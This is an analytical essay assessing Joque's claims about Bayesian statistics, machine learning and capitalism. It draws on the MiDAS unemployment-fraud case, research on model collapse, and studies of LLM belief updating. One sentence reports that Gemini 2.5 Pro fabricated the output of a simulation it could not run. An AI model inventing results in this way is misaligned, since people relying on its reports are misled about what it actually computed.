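The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), the case that prompted Joque's thinking, is a poor example of machine learning. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). It ran on logic trees, fixed "if this, then that" rules that the state's unemployment agency wrote.

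When an employer's wage records didn't match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The program classified claimants as having committed fraud if they failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same if they ticked certain answers, even if they also said that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not judge intent. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not respond to a questionnaire posted to her online account, received a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

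The system produced no probability, such as 30%, to compare with a threshold. Staff could also make the same decisions, and they used the same logic trees when they did. In a 2021 opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that an agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, said he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

Joque told Nobbs that MiDAS kicked 34,000 people off benefits, but the official figure counts cases, and some people had more than one. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 40,195 findings of fraud that the computer made by itself between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review had put the error rate at 93%. The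 agency also reversed 44% of the cases that the computer had opened and then passed to an investigator.

Most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. Not everyone lost current benefits. The appeals court noted in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw) that the four people still suing in 2023 had already stopped claiming benefits when the agency accused them. The state sought to collect from them months or years later, through their wages, tax refunds or new claims.

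None of this weakens Joque's account of objectification, in which an object takes over decisions that people would otherwise have to make and defend. MiDAS may be the clearest example in his work, and he told Baroncelli that the software was "just flat out wrong". But the damage came from a handful of fixed rules that did not depend on a Bayesian revolution. The case therefore supports his worry about who gets to decide, but not his history of statistics.

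### Models trained on their own output

Joque made one prediction that later events can test. He told Baroncelli that language models would fill the internet with text, that later models would train on it, and that there was a "distinct risk" that this would make them worse. He cited studies in which models trained on earlier models' output became incomprehensible.

When models learn from the output of other models, rare things disappear first, and each generation loses more. If a word makes up one in every thousand words of ordinary writing, a thousand-word sample will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that missed the word would never use it, and neither would any model trained on that model's output. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of decline in a small language model. The model deteriorated much less when they kept a tenth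 of the original human text in the training data.

Their main experiment replaced the old data at every step, but in practice the human writing usually remains when generated text is added. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this kind of accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error keeps growing if each generation's data replace the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

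Developers have since trained models on generated material deliberately. They can run a program the model wrote to see if it works, or compare its answer to a math problem with the known answer, and keep what passes. These checks add information that the model's output didn't contain. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by rewarding answers that passed such checks.

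By late 2026 the best language models were far better at programming and mathematics than the ones Joque was discussing, so his prediction about the models was wrong. He also predicted that the internet would fill with poor writing and that search would get worse. This could still happen while models improve, because developers can filter their training data more easily than readers can filter the web.

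The reason for the improvement is also awkward for Joque's argument. A model rewarded for each correct proof learns from payoff, as he would expect, but here the payoff is for being right. Payoff and truth diverge when whoever sets the reward wants something other than truth, as Uber did.

### Reach and remedy

Schneiß thinks that Joque overestimates how far these systems reach. Joque takes most of his examples from companies built around data, and Schneiß argues that in ordinary firms, introducing them is more complicated and causes more conflict. The spread of AI since Schneiß wrote in January 2024 has weakened this objection, though a firm can use a system widely without letting it determine how the firm is run.

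Schneiß's complaint about labour is harder to answer. People must produce and classify data before a machine can learn from it, and Schneiß cites the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI used, for less than two dollars an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Joque can reply that his account of objectification would lead us to expect hidden labour. But then the workers should be central to the account. If they create the value, it comes from labour, as Marx said, and not from the automatic calculation of probabilities, where Schneiß takes Joque to locate more and more of it. Muldoon describes the platforms as better at capturing value than at creating it, a description that fits Greyball well.

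Taylor Hines, writing in Damage, points out an apparent contradiction in Joque's book. Joque says that exposing how an algorithm works won't take away its power, then spends much of the book explaining how algorithms work. He ends by calling for "new mysteries", which Hines thinks could free nobody while people's material circumstances stay the same. Joque told Nobbs that exposure is only an aid to building something fairer, which resolves the contradiction but doesn't answer Hines's second point. What happened in Michigan favours Hines, because the changes there didn't require a new mathematics. A lawsuit forced the state to suspend collections and review its findings, and the legislature banned fraud decisions based only on discrepancies found by a computer.

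The most common complaint is that Joque doesn't say what he wants instead. Süß learns "very little" about what the new mysteries would be, and Beer writes that the proposed future "remains only an impression". Muldoon asks which organisations a revolutionary mathematician should join, and himself proposes putting digital platforms under the ownership of workers, cities and states. Joque admitted to Baroncelli that he would have been more concrete about the way forward if he had known what it was.

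Joque replies to Muldoon that new owners who keep the old way of calculating will "only reproduce the logic we hope to escape". The MiDAS case supports this, since the agency that ran the system was already publicly owned and still demanded penalties of up to four times the overpayment from people it had not shown to be dishonest. But the agency needed a different loss function and a duty to investigate before accusing anyone, and both are much easier to describe than a new mystery.

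## Whether statistics and machine learning became Bayesian

Joque told Baroncelli that frequentist statistics dominated until about the 1970s or 1980s, when Bayesian methods began to take over. In *Real Life*, he writes that Bayesian probability provides the logic behind Google's search engine, spam filters and election-night forecast needles. In his account, the change in statistics opened the way for machine learning.

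Joque also matches each school of statistics to a kind of economy. In his book, he writes that Fisher developed statistics for an agrarian society, and Neyman and Pearson for an industrial one, in a sentence Abby Cartus quotes in Closed Form. Bayes, through his modern interpreters, provided "a statistical theory for the information age". In another passage, quoted in Damage, Joque says that Bayesian statistics gives informational capitalism "methods and an ideology". A society could have one without the other if, for example, people praised Bayesian thinking but used different methods.

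### Fertilizer, beer and Laplace

Cartus, a statistician in clinical research, had read three of the book's eight chapters when she published her criticism in November 2024. She may have missed later qualifications, but her objection to the word "agrarian" doesn't depend on them. In 1919 Fisher went to work at Rothamsted, an English research station that the fertilizer manufacturer John Bennet Lawes had founded in 1843. His experiments there compared crop yields under different chemical fertilizers. He corresponded with William Gosset, the head brewer at Guinness, who worked out how to draw conclusions from small samples. This was science for industry, so the first step of Joque's scheme fails. He could drop that step without weakening his argument much, because he only needs to contrast Bayes with everyone else.

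Cartus also objects that the Bayesian revolution is a return to an older approach. Before the 1920s, most people who worked on probability reasoned from evidence back to its causes, as the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had done, and on her account the frequentists were a brief interruption. But according to Schneiß, Joque himself dates the foundations of Bayesian statistics to the eighteenth century and sees the breakthrough in its application.

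Bayesian inference had to wait for computers before it could be widely applied. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis. This calculation takes one line for two hypotheses about a coin, but a model with ten unknown quantities, each with 100 possible values, has 10^20 combinations to average over. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this by moving at random among the combinations, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability, so the statistician only has to count the visits. Physicists published the method in 1953, and statisticians took it up widely around 1990. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, credit such methods with the rise of Bayesian applications. This roughly fits Joque's dates, but it attributes the rise to easier calculation, which helped every kind of statistics.

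Cartus cites the statistician Bradley Efron, who argued in the 1980s that frequentist methods were popular because they were easier to apply and almost automatic. Joque thinks Bayesian methods are easier to automate. Both can be right, because Efron was thinking of researchers and Joque was thinking of computers.

Governments, as well as companies, were early users of Bayes' rule. According to McGrayne, in *The Theory That Would Not Die*, Britain and the United States used it secretly during the Second World War and the Cold War, while most statisticians were still arguing about whether it was respectable. Its wartime use began before informational capitalism existed.

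### How far the methods have spread

Cartus says that frequentist methods are still the norm in fields such as hers, and counts of published papers support her. For a 2016 paper in the medical journal JAMA, David Chavalarias and colleagues searched nearly 13 million biomedical abstracts by computer for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the one observed if only chance were at work, like the 1.4% in Fisher's tea experiment. The share of abstracts with a p-value rose from 7.3% in 1990 to 15.6% in 2014, a period when Bayesian methods were supposed to be taking over. The researchers also read 99 full papers that contained data, of which 55 gave p-values and none used Bayesian methods. A sample of 99 could miss something rare, but if even 3% of such papers had been Bayesian, it would probably have included at least one.

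The evidence from psychology supports Joque a little more. Rens van de Schoot and colleagues found 1,579 Bayesian psychology articles from 1990 to 2015 and concluded that the approach was spreading, though they too said psychologists used frequentist tools most.

Medicine has since begun to move toward Bayesian methods. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on using them for the main analysis in trials of drugs and biological products. The agency thinks they may be especially valuable for rare diseases and children's diseases, where patients are few and data from earlier studies can help. Until then, Bayesian methods had played only a limited part in the trials that decide whether a drug is approved, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

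The guidance holds Bayesian methods to a frequentist standard. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that companies must justify their priors and work out a design's "operating characteristics" in advance, often by simulation. A company might simulate 10,000 trials of a drug that does nothing and count how many meet the design's criterion for success. This estimates the design's long-run rate of false positives, which is a frequentist measure.

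Bayesians also borrow from frequentist statistics. Cartus points out that they usually take their priors from published frequencies, such as the rate of heart attacks among middle-aged men. Schneiß thinks Joque exaggerates the break between the two schools, and on this evidence he is right. Drug trials also fit poorly with Joque's economic argument. Few industries care more about payoff than pharmaceuticals, yet drug companies kept using frequentist methods for decades, largely because a government agency expected it.

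### What working Bayesians do

In *Real Life*, Joque says Bayesians have stopped formulating and testing hypotheses and instead update a model. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi agree that this is the usual picture but think it is wrong. They argue that good Bayesians test their models and throw out the ones that fail.

Bayesian updating isn't enough because it can only divide probability among the hypotheses you started with. Suppose you allow only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it has two heads, and then see twenty flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The first tail rules out a two-headed coin, so Bayes' theorem gives the fair coin a probability of 100%, even though anyone who looks at the flips can see that neither hypothesis explains the pattern. In social science, Gelman and Shalizi say, all of the starting hypotheses are false.

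Their own example concerns income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his collaborators began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. The model didn't fit when they plotted it against survey answers, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that a model was true. After the 2008 election even the improved model failed, and they had to expand it again.

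Gelman and Shalizi concede that theirs is a minority view and that the idea of updating one's belief in competing models is far more popular. So the ideology Joque describes exists. But if Gelman and Shalizi are right, some of the most successful Bayesian work doesn't follow it, which weakens his argument about methods.

### How a neural network learns

Today's best-known AI systems are neural networks, which engineers don't train by Bayesian updating. A network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a loss function, and for each batch of examples a computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that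 came next.

A coin example shows the difference from Bayesian inference. The model has one parameter, p, its probability of heads, and the loss for each flip is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the result. After a head, the slope of the loss is −1/p, so training raises p by the step size times 1/p. If p starts at 0.5 and the engineer has set a step size of 0.05, the first head raises p by 0.05 × 2, to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.683. If every flip is heads, p rises until it reaches 1, and the model then assigns tails a probability of zero.

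A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely ends up less certain. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives this person a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next flip is heads.

The Bayesian also accounts for the amount of evidence. Suppose the model's estimate and the Bayesian's are both 0.5. One more head raises the model's estimate to 0.6, whether it follows ten flips or ten thousand. The same head raises the Bayesian's estimate to 0.54 if it follows five heads and five tails, but hardly changes it after 5,000 of each. Engineers usually shrink the step size as training goes on, but they choose the rate themselves rather than deriving it from Bayes' theorem.

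A penalty that keeps parameters away from extreme values can narrow the gap. If you add the loss from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the best value of p after ten real heads is 11/12, the same as the Bayesian's answer. Such penalties, known as regularization, are common in machine learning. In *Making Statistics Work* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026), Gelman regards Bayesian inference as a way to make sense of them. But the trained model still has one value for each parameter, while a Bayesian would have a probability for every possible value.

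Cartus therefore has a good case that machine learning is optimization and can use almost any statistical technique. She attributes the power of recent models to growth in computing and data, much of it gathered by tracking how people use their phones. Her explanation is also economic, but it doesn't depend on Bayesian inference.

Joque had partly anticipated her in 2018, when he and Cheney-Lippold conceded that machine learning is often not wholly Bayesian but called Bayesianism "a spark that has led to a much broader revolution". A Bayesian origin is hard to find in the history of neural networks. In 1958, decades before the Bayesian revival, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early network that learned by adjusting its connections.

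Spam filters fit the claim better. Many early ones used a method called naive Bayes, and Joque quotes Peter Norvig of Google as saying that dozens of projects there started with it. Such a filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, and combines the counts with Bayes' theorem as if the words were independent. If a word is ten times as common in spam, its appearance multiplies the odds of spam by ten. But these probabilities are frequencies, so a frequentist could use Bayes' theorem in this way without accepting that probability is a degree of belief.

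### Whether language models update by Bayes' theorem

A network trained by non-Bayesian methods could still learn to behave like a Bayesian. When a language model receives new information in a conversation, its parameters stay fixed but its answers change, and researchers have tested whether those changes match Bayes' rule.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the probabilities that language models assigned to different endings of a sentence, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as a favourite author. They then added a clue, such as a taste for social observers, and compared the change in the odds with the change that Bayes' theorem implied from the model's own probabilities. The correlation between the two changes rose from 0.48 in a small model to 0.74 in one about a hundred times larger. But every model's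 odds changed too little, and even the larger model's changed only about half as much as they should have on a logarithmic scale.

Models did worse with medical evidence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The revised probabilities were far from what Bayes' theorem required and generally predicted diabetes less accurately than the models' estimates from the partial record.

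Pal and colleagues also asked the models for probabilities on open forecasting questions and then had them bet on the same questions at given odds. The models' bets matched the side favoured by their own stated probabilities at most 79% of the time, and for some models less than half the time. This is a problem for anyone who defines a belief as a betting price, because the probabilities these models stated differed from those implied by their bets.

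Language models can be trained to approximate Bayesian inference more closely. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then showed them which one the traveller preferred. After five rounds, an ideal Bayesian program picked the right flight 81% of the time and human volunteers 47%. Models not trained for the task scored between 37% and 58%, and most had barely improved since the first round. Three of the smaller models reached 68% to 76% when trained to copy the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses, but only 53% to 62% when trained on the traveller's true choices.

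*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used the same task. A model trained on the Bayesian's guesses matched the Bayesian choice 84% of the time, against 69% for one trained on right answers. The researchers could read an estimate of the traveller's tastes from the network's internal activity, and when they transplanted this estimate into the other model, that model matched the Bayesian choice more often. So a network can come to hold something like a posterior, but it did so less well when the researchers rewarded it simply for being right, which is closer to how Joque describes learning in a market.

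Being more Bayesian isn't always an advantage. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that some ways of giving evidence to models led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led the models to use a rule of thumb that often did better on the task. They took this as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. As with the alternating coin, exact updating can't make up for a bad set of hypotheses.

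The best results come from models that can reason at length before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and asked models to identify which protein they had. Without reasoning, the models updated badly, and their final success rates fell at least 30 percentage points short of an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer on the simpler worlds. The harder worlds had no simple formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, identified the need for a simulation but made up the output. It matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run its own code.

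Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, most models gave incoherent probabilities in more than half of the 30 cases. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini gave incoherent probabilities in 10% of cases and Gemma, a smaller Google model, in only one case.

These models can therefore do Bayesian inference when they work through it step by step. This ability is useful to anyone who wants an AI to weigh evidence, but it came after the boom in machine learning, so it can't have caused the boom.

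### Chicago, Hayek and de Finetti

Bayesian methods spread in the decades when Margaret Thatcher, Ronald Reagan and their successors were deregulating markets. The timing proves little, because personal computers spread in the same decades. The argument would be stronger with evidence that the people who developed Bayesian statistics shared ideas with advocates of free markets.

Gelman writes on his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, that some researchers in the 1950s, including Savage and the free-market economist Milton Friedman, wanted to unite subjective probability with the knowledge scattered through markets. He thinks the attempt was bound to fail with the tools of the time.

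Savage and Friedman had worked together in a wartime research group and were later colleagues at the University of Chicago. In 1948 they published a paper on why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that an extra dollar usually matters less the more you have, except over a middle range where it might lift you into a higher social class. Their collaboration does link a founder of modern Bayesian statistics to a founder of neoliberal economics, but the paper is about how much people value money, and it treats the odds as known. Savage published his theory of subjective probability six years later.

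The work of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gives Joque's argument more support. In a 1945 essay, Hayek described prices as a way of passing on knowledge that no one person has. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he described the mind as a network of connections that sorts sensations by their links to one another. Rosenblatt cited that book in his 1958 paper on the perceptron.

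Cartus goes further and wrongly says that Hayek invented the artificial neural network as a model of how price information moves through a market. *The Sensory Order* is a work of psychology that grew out of a manuscript Hayek wrote as a student in 1920, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. Rosenblatt knew Hayek's book, but his citation doesn't show that he needed it. The citation is still the most direct connection between market theory and machine learning, and it helps Joque's comparison of the two, although it doesn't involve Bayesian inference.

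De Finetti, who did more than anyone to define probability by betting, was critical of the free market. He praised Fascism at the end of his 1931 essay *Probabilismo*, and in a 1935 article, *Il tragico sofisma* ("The tragic sophism"), he attacked the idea that free competition leads to the best result for society. Joque could answer that the form of a theory matters more than its author's politics, but then he couldn't use the politics of Friedman and Hayek to support his argument either.
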